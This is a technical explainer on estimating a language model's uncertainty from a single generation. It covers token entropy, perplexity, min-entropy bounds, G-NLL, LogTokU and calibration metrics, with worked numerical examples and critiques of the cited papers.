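# Estimating a Language Model's Uncertainty from a Single Generation

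## What one generation reveals about a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a score meant to track how likely the answer is to be wrong. Language models write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones, so an answer's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. With a usable score, a developer can withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person to check.

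Several well-known methods estimate a model's uncertainty by generating many answers to one question and measuring how much the answers disagree. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. But a single generation also provides evidence of uncertainty, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment before writing one. An estimate based on these probabilities needs only one answer and some arithmetic.

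### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At step $t$ the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a real number, the logit $z_t(v)$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_t(v)=\frac{\exp(z_t(v)/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_t(u)/T)}$$

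These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The constant $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. For example, a distribution of (0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05) at $T=1$ becomes roughly (0.60, 0.39, 0.01, 0.01) at $T=0.5$. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhu and colleagues build a score from raw logits because the probabilities don't reflect the logits' absolute size.

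A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding unlikely candidates, for example all but the $k$ most probable. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next distribution, so each distribution depends on every earlier choice. A trace is the record of the tokens and the distributions at each step of one generation. It therefore describes only the path that the model took.

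### The basic quantities

Write $y_t$ for the token that the model produced at step $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens. Its surprisal is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats:

$$s_t=-\ln p_t(y_t)$$

Token entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution at that step:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and $\ln m$ when $m$ tokens share it equally. Unlike surprisal, entropy does not depend on which token the decoding rule draws.

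The probability of the whole answer, given the prompt, is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t(y_t)$$

Each extra token multiplies in another factor of at most 1, so long answers get low sequence probabilities whatever their quality. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the surprisals before exponentiating:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t\Big)$$

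A perplexity of 1 means that every token had probability 1. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens at each step.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats when they have no token in common. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the distributions at consecutive steps of one answer to measure how abruptly the model's predictions change.

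*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), uses "entropy" for a method that averages length-normalised surprisal over several sampled answers, whereas token entropy, as defined above, requires only one step of one answer.

### A three-token answer

Suppose a model answers in three tokens, only four tokens have nonzero probability at each step, and greedy decoding picks the most probable one each time.

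| Step | Candidate probabilities | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The entropy at step 2 is 0.50 × 0.693 + 0.40 × 0.916 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 1.01. The sequence probability is 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.4365. The surprisals average 0.276 nats, so the perplexity is $e^{0.276}\approx1.32$.

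The mean entropy is 0.54 nats and the maximum is 1.01, while the highest possible value with four candidates is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The mean suggests moderate uncertainty throughout the answer, but the maximum shows that the model came close to writing something else at one step. The gap widens as the answer gets longer. Adding 27 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each lowers the mean to 0.06 and leaves the maximum at 1.01.

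Real answers look more like the padded version. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy across more than a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. Taking the mean over such a trace therefore involves averaging mostly near-zero values.

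The maximum tends to rise with the length of the answer, even if nothing else changes, because a longer answer has more chances for a spike. A spike can also mark a choice that has no bearing on correctness. The high-entropy tokens that Wang and colleagues found were mostly connectives such as "however" and "thus". *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the choice of connective from the choice of content in a constructed example. At one position the connective is uncertain, but the content has an entropy of only 0.08 nats. At another the connective is settled, but the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats.

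Step 2 of the three-token answer has the same ambiguity. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* that a split between "big" and "small", which is a conflict over the facts, can have exactly the same probabilities as a split between "big" and "huge", which is a choice of synonym. No function of the probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases, because its input is the same in both.

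JSD uses token identities only to match candidates from one step to the next. With the probabilities in the table, the divergence between steps 1 and 2 is 0.17 nats if the same four candidates hold the same ranks at both steps, and 0.69 nats if the two steps share no candidates. Neighbouring positions in a sentence usually have different words, so a high divergence can be normal.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an intuition for why a model's token probabilities might indicate whether its statements are true. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned the player many times should put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution should be flat, and whichever profession the decoding rule picks is likely to be false. The paper uses this idea to define four scores for a sentence: the mean and maximum surprisal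 across its tokens, and the mean and maximum entropy.

A flat distribution can reflect aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data or the task, as when a question is ambiguous or has several valid answers, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and better data or a better model could reduce it. Whether a single distribution is enough to tell the two apart is a theoretical question.

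### Levels of access and families of methods

The model's interface determines which of the quantities above an outsider can compute. If it returns only text, the outsider can compute none of them. Some interfaces, though not all commercial ones, also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, for the $k$ most likely tokens at each step (top-k). These are enough to compute surprisal if the produced token is among the $k$, and to approximate entropy and JSD. The full distribution over the vocabulary gives exact values, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can record it. The deepest level of access adds hidden states, the internal vectors from which the network computes its logits.

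Truncating to the top $k$ tokens can lower the measured entropy. Chen and colleagues keep 50 candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and treat every other token as having probability zero. The error is often small with 50 candidates, but not with very few. For example, if an interface returned only the two leading candidates at step 2 above, rescaling would give 0.56 and 0.44, and the entropy would drop from 1.01 to 0.69 nats.

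Papers use different names for these levels of access. Kang and colleagues and Goldshtein and colleagues call access to text and token probabilities "gray-box", while Chen and colleagues call it "black-box". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods that use token probabilities as "white-box". From here on, black-box access means access to the output text and top-k log-probabilities, but not to weights or hidden states.

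The main families of methods differ in the access they need and in how much text they make the model generate.

| Family | What it reads | Minimum access | One generation, no auxiliary model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scores | Token probabilities, regardless of order | Top-k log-probabilities | Yes |
| Trajectory scores | When or how the distributions change | Top-k log-probabilities | Yes |
| Confidence in words | The model's own statement | Text | Only if the statement comes with the answer |
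| Multi-sample methods | Disagreement among several answers | Text; some also use log-probabilities | No |
| Ensembles | Disagreement among several models | Usually weights | No |
| Hidden-state probes | Internal vectors | Hidden states | Yes, but not with black-box access |

A static score reduces the trace to one number that doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Perplexity, sequence probability, and mean and maximum entropy are all static, as are several simpler measures that *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes for generated code. One is the margin score, which is 1 minus the gap between the two largest probabilities. In the example, the margin score is 0.04 at step 1 and 0.90 at step 2.

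Trajectory scores keep some information about order. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages a confidence measure over sliding windows and keeps the least confident tenth, or uses only the last 2,048 tokens, because a whole-trace average can hide a breakdown in the middle. The paper uses these scores to weight votes among many answers, but each score comes from one trace.

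A small classifier that takes the sequence of log-probabilities as input also meets the condition in the table's last column, because it is not a language model and needs no second answer. However, it has to be trained on examples whose correctness is known. Most hidden-state probes, such as those in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), need such examples too, along with access to the model's hidden states.

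A model can state its confidence in the same generation as its answer if the prompt asks for both the answer and a number from 0 to 100. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true takes another call. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also scores hedging phrases such as "probably" and counts this as a single-generation method. This report classes it as an auxiliary-model method because a separate language model reads the hedges. Stated confidence is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

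Multi-sample methods fail the condition by design. SelfCheckGPT, for example, draws 20 further answers and checks each sentence of the original against them. Ensembles need several trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it uses one network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off. The answer's text can stay fixed, but the method needs repeated passes and control over the network, which an interface that returns only text and log-probabilities does not give.

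### Ranking answers and stating a probability

A developer who can check only one answer in ten needs a score that identifies the riskiest tenth, but one who weighs the harm of an error against the effort of checking needs a score that gives the actual chance of an error.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A risk-coverage curve shows how well the same scores work for choosing which answers to keep. It plots the error rate among the kept answers (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage), with the least uncertain answers kept first. Confident errors, which are wrong answers with low measured uncertainty throughout, worsen both measures because they are ranked among the right answers at the low-uncertainty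 end.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities of being right and observed accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{mean confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

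Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong. Score A assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. Score B assigns 0.50 to all ten.

| | AUROC | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Score B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Score A ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but its values average 97% when only 50% of the answers are correct. The average of Score B matches the true accuracy, but the score is useless for choosing which answers to check. B's fault is more serious because a developer with some answers of known correctness can map A's values to calibrated probabilities without changing the ranking, while no remapping of B's values can make them separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

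Most static scores need such a mapping anyway. Entropy, for example, is measured in nats and isn't a probability. Tao and colleagues convert perplexity into an uncertainty between 0 and 1 by subtracting its inverse from 1. This gives 0.24 for the three-token answer, while subtracting the sequence probability from 1 gives 0.56. Neither number is necessarily the probability that the answer is wrong.

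In practice, too, the two abilities don't always go together. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and found that calibration error and AUROC were generally only weakly correlated, in some cases hardly at all. Ou and colleagues ran 16 methods on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.71 with a calibration error of 0.74. A multi-sample measure called eccentricity had the lowest calibration error, 0.41, but its AUROC was 0.37, which means it ranked right and wrong answers in the wrong order more often than chance would.

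## Theory: what the probability of one answer can and cannot measure

Perplexity, sequence probability and mean entropy all come from the same token probabilities, and their definitions give no reason to prefer one over another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) looks for a reason in the theory of scoring rules, which statisticians use to grade probabilistic forecasts.

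### From scoring rules to one answer

A scoring rule $S(P,y)$ assigns a penalty to a forecast $P$ once the outcome $y$ is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, 2024). It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

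For a language model, the forecast is the distribution $P$ over whole answers to a prompt. Let $Q$ be the distribution that another plausible model, fitted to the same training data, would give. Aichberger and colleagues average the penalty over answers drawn from $P$ and over all plausible $Q$, and split the result in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[S(Q,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[S(P,y)]+\mathbb{E}_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[S(Q,y)-S(P,y)]$$

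The first term on the right, which Aichberger and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty, depends only on the model at hand. The second, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is the extra penalty from not knowing which model is right. Computing this penalty would require weighing every possible setting of billions of parameters, so the paper omits it, as most practical methods do. The remaining term measures how widely the model's own answers vary, not whether they are true. Aichberger and colleagues accept that a model can be confidently wrong when its training data repeat the same error.

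The choice of scoring rule decides what the first term looks like. The log score, $-\ln P(y)$, turns it into the Shannon entropy of the answer distribution:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens, so researchers usually estimate the sum by sampling some answers and averaging their surprisals.

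The zero-one score gives a penalty of 0 if the forecast's most likely answer $y^*$ occurs and 1 if any other answer does. Under the model's own distribution, $y^*$ occurs with probability $P(y^*)$, so the expected penalty is $1-P(y^*)$, which depends on the probability of only one answer. Using $-\ln P(y^*)$ instead ranks prompts in the same order. This quantity is the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer, also known as the min-entropy. It can't exceed the Shannon entropy, because the Shannon entropy is the average of $-\ln P(y)$ under the model's distribution and the min-entropy is its smallest value.

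The paper misstates the zero-one score here. It gives the score as a penalty of $1-P(y)$ when $y=y^*$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $P(y^*)(1-P(y^*))$. This average is close to zero both when the top answer is nearly certain and when it is very unlikely. The paper's final measure is still sound, because it follows from the standard zero-one loss, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) sets out.

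The simplification loses information because the zero-one score depends only on a forecast's top answer. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that this makes the score proper but not strictly proper, unlike the log score. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and another gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The min-entropy is 0.69 nats for both, while the Shannon entropies are 0.69 and 2.65. For a developer who shows users one answer that is either right or wrong, the min-entropy is arguably the better match, since the number of alternatives doesn't change the chance that the top answer is wrong.

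Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the min-entropy is easier to estimate. Let $P_\varepsilon$ be the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. If answers are sampled from the model's own distribution, $\ln(1/\delta)/P_\varepsilon$ samples are enough to estimate the min-entropy to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For the Shannon entropy, $(b-a)^2\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any answer. At 95% confidence, the min-entropy bound is nine samples if $P_\varepsilon=0.36$, and the Shannon entropy bound is 738 if the log-probabilities span 10 nats and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The comparison is loose because both bounds are sufficient but not necessary. It also depends on the answers being short. In a long text, the near-best answers could easily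 have a total probability of one in a million, which would raise the min-entropy bound to three million samples.

### Where greedy decoding misses the best answer

Finding $y^*$ exactly would still require a search through every possible answer. Aichberger and colleagues therefore take the most likely token at each step, which is ordinary greedy decoding, and call the result G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\max_v p_t(v)$$

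The most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely answer. Suppose that every answer has two tokens, with these probabilities:

| First token | Second token | Answer probability | Surprisal (nats) | Sum of token entropies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.6) | c (0.5) | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| a (0.6) | d (0.5) | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| b (0.4) | e (0.9) | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| b (0.4) | f (0.1) | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.00 |

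Greedy decoding picks "a" first and ends with an answer that has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses "b e", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. G-NLL is therefore 1.20 nats, while the true min-entropy is 1.02 nats. G-NLL can overestimate min-entropy but never underestimate it, because the greedy answer can't be more probable than the most probable answer. The overestimate has no upper limit. If "a" led to a thousand equally likely continuations, the greedy answer would have probability 0.0006, while "b e" would still have 0.36.

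Beam search, which carries several partial answers forward, finds "b e" with two beams. Aichberger and colleagues simulated random answer distributions small enough to enumerate, and greedy decoding reliably found the best answer in all but one of their settings. But the simulated answers had at most four tokens, drawn from vocabularies of 20 or 100, so they are weak evidence that greedy decoding would find the best answer when answers are a paragraph long.

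For error detection, the gap matters less than it appears to in the table, because G-NLL approximates the min-entropy but exactly equals the surprisal of the greedy answer, which is usually the answer the user sees. A fresh sample from this model would repeat "a c" 30% of the time.

### What the token entropies add up to

One trace can also estimate the Shannon entropy over whole answers, provided that the decoding rule samples the path. An answer's surprisal is the sum of its token surprisals $s_t$. Given the text $y_{<t}$ before step $t$, the expected surprisal of the next token is by definition the token entropy $H_t$. Averaging over everything the model might have written before each step gives

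$$H(Y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t\Big]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid y_{<t}]\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

This is the chain rule of entropy. It holds for answers of different lengths if the end-of-answer marker counts as a token and every later step has zero entropy. The sum of token entropies along one sampled path is therefore an unbiased estimate of $H(Y)$. In the table, 60% of sampled paths start with "a" and have an entropy sum of 1.37 nats, and 40% start with "b" and have a sum of 1.00. The weighted average is 1.22 nats, the same as the entropy computed directly from the four answer probabilities.

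An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. If "a" in the example had only one possible ending and "b" had 100 equally likely ones, the entropy over answers would be 2.52 nats, but a single path would give either 0.67 or 5.28. Averaging over a few paths helps, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses two to four. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also replaces sampled values with exact averages at each step, but does so to estimate the divergence between two models.

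*Entropy-Aligned Decoding* also argues that summed token entropies vary less from path to path than summed surprisals do. This is true of each step alone, but not always of the sum. Suppose a model has three equally likely answers, one starting with "a" and two with "b". Each answer has a surprisal of 1.10 nats, equal to the entropy of the answer distribution, so surprisal does not vary between answers. But the summed token entropy is 0.64 nats on the "a" path and 1.33 on each "b" path.

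The estimate is biased on a greedy path because the proof weights each possible beginning by its probability, whereas greedy decoding always follows the same one. In the table, the greedy estimate is always 1.37 nats instead of 1.22, and in the example with 100 endings it is always 0.67 instead of 2.52. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and repeating the generation won't reduce the error because the greedy path never changes. Sampling at a low temperature causes a similar bias if the entropies come from the distributions at temperature 1. If they come from the low-temperature distributions, the sum is an unbiased estimate of the entropy at that low temperature, not at temperature 1.

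The two measures therefore need different traces: G-NLL needs greedy decoding, and the entropy estimate needs sampling.

### Dividing by length

Both sums tend to grow as answers get longer, which is the usual argument for dividing by the number of tokens. Dividing G-NLL by length gives the mean surprisal of the greedy answer, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.

Dividing by length can change which answer ranks as more uncertain. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 1, and a twenty-token answer has one token at 0.1 and nineteen at 0.99. Their total surprisals are 0.69 and 2.49 nats, so the longer answer is more uncertain. Their means per token are 0.35 and 0.12, which reverses the order. If the token at 0.1 is the name or date the question asked for, the other nineteen dilute the uncertainty about the token that matters. Aichberger and colleagues found that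 length normalisation lowered G-NLL's AUROC in all 18 of their comparisons, most of all for full-sentence answers, and they attribute the drop to this dilution.

The derivation also doesn't apply to length-normalised probabilities. For the four answers in the table, these are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.20, which add up to 1.90. So they are not probabilities of answers, and $1$ minus the largest isn't an expected zero-one penalty.

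Dividing the entropy sum by answer length causes a similar problem. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a one-token answer or a ten-token answer, and every token after the first is certain. The sum is 0.69 nats for either answer, which is the model's entropy over answers. The mean is 0.69 for the short answer and 0.07 for the long one, so it depends on which answer the model sampled. Mean token entropy may still be useful for predicting errors, but it measures average uncertainty per token rather than uncertainty over answers.

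### Three wordings or three answers

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and several strings can have the same meaning. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of a sum of money that a model can write in words or as a decimal. Suppose a model asked for a price gives a probability of one third each to "ten cents", "10 cents" and "0.10 dollars". A second model gives one third each to "5 cents", "10 cents" and "15 cents". The entropy and min-entropy over strings are both 1.10 nats for each model, but only the second model is uncertain about the price.

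The chain rule shows how much of the entropy comes from wording. If each string has one meaning $C$, then

$$H(Y)=H(C)+H(Y\mid C)$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the meaning, and the second is uncertainty about how to phrase it. For the first model $H(C)$ is 0, and for the second $H(Y\mid C)$ is 0. Since $H(Y\mid C)$ can't be negative, entropy over strings is always at least as large as the uncertainty about meaning.

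The most likely string can also differ in meaning from the answer the model gives the most total probability. Suppose "5 cents" has a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wordings of ten cents has 0.2. The most likely string is "5 cents", although ten cents has a total probability of 0.6. Semantic entropy, a multi-sample method, groups sampled answers by meaning for this reason. Aichberger and colleagues define a version of their measure that uses the most likely meaning instead of the most likely string, but they know of no efficient way to compute it from one answer.

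A prompt can reduce the problem by limiting how the answer can be worded. When the model must reply with a single letter or a whole number, $H(Y\mid C)$ is close to zero, so the probability of a string is nearly the probability of its meaning. In an essay or a chain of reasoning, most of the measured entropy could come from phrasing.

### Chance or ignorance

Even after all variation in wording is removed, a 50% probability can still reflect either randomness in the outcome or the model's lack of knowledge. A model predicting a fair coin toss can do no better than 50/50, however much data it is trained on. A model that has no idea which of two villages an obscure poet came from may also give 50/50, but more training data could supply the answer.

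Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the difference precise by comparing the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$:

$$\text{CE}(p^*,p)=H(p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of true answers under the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. Tomov and colleagues call $H(p^*)$ aleatoric and the divergence epistemic. By their definitions, all 0.69 nats are aleatoric for the coin and epistemic for the poet. Aichberger and colleagues would call the 0.69 nats aleatoric in both cases because it is the entropy of the model's own distribution.

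Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone can recover the epistemic part. For any $p$ over $K$ possible answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution equals $p$. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the answer least likely under $p$, the divergence is at least $\ln K$, because $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$. A function of $p$ alone must return the same value in both cases.

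Entropy does work when each question has exactly one right answer, as in many benchmarks. The epistemic uncertainty is then the surprisal of that answer, and higher entropy raises the minimum value this surprisal can take. For example, with two candidate answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the right one has a surprisal of at least about 0.22 nats.

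Low entropy gives only a probabilistic guarantee that an answer is right. An entropy of 0.2 nats or less means that some answer has a probability of about 0.95 or more. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a surprisal of at least 3.0 nats, and a model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. With an average loss of 0.3 nats, and 80% of questions below the entropy threshold, the theorem guarantees that at least 87% of those low-entropy answers are right. This guarantee does not apply to a new set of questions on which the average loss is higher.

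The ambiguity harms error detection when a question has several acceptable answers, but not when it has only one. A guess at the coin is wrong half the time, and so is a guess at the poet's village if the model is well calibrated, so 50% is the correct estimate for both. Tomov and colleagues include the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", which has three acceptable answers, and estimate from counts in a text corpus that heat, fuel and oxygen have shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that matches those shares has nearly the maximum entropy for three answers, yet every answer it gives is correct. On two datasets of such questions, the methods they tested did little better than chance at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

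*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses this by adding a separate signal for how ambiguous the question is and using it to adjust the uncertainty score. This is consistent with the proof because the signal comes from outside the distribution.

The proof lets the truth be anything, whatever the model outputs. The same construction would defeat a score based on a full trace, raw logits or hidden states, because those could also stay fixed while the truth varies. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but not a correlation. If training affects a model differently when it has seen several right answers than when it has seen none, a score could detect the difference.

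### LogTokU: treating logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, propose that the size of the logits is such a mark. In their motivating example, LLaMA-2, an open-weight model, gave its top token a probability of only 0.377 when asked to name a president, because it had learned the names of many presidents. When asked how the universe will end, it gave its top token a probability of 0.828, although physicists haven't settled the question. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), assumes that a token's logit grows as the model is trained on more similar contexts. A model trained on three answers once each would then have the same probabilities as a model trained on them a thousand times each, but different logits.

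The method models this with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. Its parameters $\alpha_k$ behave like counts. Three heads and three tails suggest that a coin is fair, and 3,000 of each suggest the same thing much more firmly. LogTokU uses the $K$ largest logits as the counts, $\alpha_k=z_k$ with total $\alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k$, and computes two scores at each step:

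$$\text{AU}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big),\qquad \text{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. AU, the aleatoric score, is the expected entropy under the Dirichlet distribution. EU, the epistemic score, falls as the logits rise. High AU with low EU is supposed to mean that the model has learned several good continuations, and high AU with high EU is supposed to mean that it has learned none. A token's reliability is $-\text{AU}\times\text{EU}$, and an answer's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

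Ma and colleagues illustrate the lost information with two pairs of logits that have the same softmax probabilities. Applying their formulas to those pairs, with $K=2$, gives:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Dirichlet mean | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.033 |

EU separates the two cases, but AU is near its maximum of 0.69 in both, while the actual token entropy is 0.37. AU doesn't describe the distribution from which the model draws its tokens, because the Dirichlet model uses the ratio of the logits and the softmax uses their difference.

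A larger difficulty is the assumption that larger logits mean more evidence. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the text nor the training loss, yet it lowers EU by a third. Ma and colleagues answer that gradient descent determines the logits' overall level in practice, and offer a proof that the leading logits grow during training. In their update rule, one step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is its probability, and lowers each other token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's own probability. The decreases also add up to $\eta(1-p_c)$, so the sum over the vocabulary stays the same, and the sum of the top $K$ rises only because the remaining logits fall. The proof therefore shows that the gap between the leading logits and the rest grows, which the full next-token distribution already reveals, but not that evidence accumulates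 in their common level.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) concede much of this in *Semantic Energy*, a later paper with the same lead author. They write that the training loss doesn't fix the scale of the logits, and that any link to confidence comes from how the network was initialised and regularised. They also find that answers with the same meaning can have different logit-based scores, so the paraphrase problem remains. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that even models trained specifically to output Dirichlet evidence can do well on practical tasks despite quantifying uncertainty poorly.

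LogTokU's results are better than its theory. Ma and colleagues tested six Llama models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted an answer as right if an automatic measure rated it similar enough to a reference answer. LogTokU reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80, which were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than token entropy's. When a language model judged correctness instead, LogTokU's AUROCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, and its lead over entropy ranged from 0.004 to 0.06. The lead also depends on which tokens are averaged. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, averaging over the 25 least reliable tokens gave LogTokU 0.80 against 0.73 for entropy, but averaging over all tokens gave 0.691 against 0.688.

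Another experiment comes closer to testing questions with several right answers. The models labelled the emotions in tweets, where more than one label can apply, and offered a second label based on an uncertainty score. EU beat the best alternative, which was token entropy for five of the six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points. With token entropy, the models offered a second label when entropy was high, but entropy could be high either because two labels fitted or because the model was unsure of both. Neither experiment compares two questions whose answers have matching probabilities when the model knows several answers to one question and none to the other, so the claim that EU separates chance from ignorance remains untested.

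LogTokU is also out of reach with black-box access. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens at that step share:

$$\ln p_t(v)=z_t(v)-\ln\sum_u e^{z_t(u)}$$

Top-k log-probabilities therefore give the differences between logits but not their common offset, and EU depends on the offset. Ma and colleagues note that most commercial models don't return logits, and that the method fails on distilled models, which learn to copy a larger model's probabilities but not necessarily the size of its logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains an auxiliary open model to reproduce a closed model's responses and reads the logits from the auxiliary model. Those logits reflect what the auxiliary model has learned, which may differ from what the original learned.

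## Benchmark tests of static scores from token probabilities

Theory can favor one static score over another, but researchers have to test whether any of them predicts errors. In the usual benchmark test, they give a model several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers and record one trace for each. They compute a score from each trace, label each answer right or wrong, and report the AUROC. Because they don't alter the model or its answers, a high AUROC establishes only a correlation between scores and labels on those questions.

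Labelling answers as right or wrong is hard because a right answer can differ in wording from the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence, recall is the fraction of the reference's words in it, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. They count an answer as right if it scores above 0.3.

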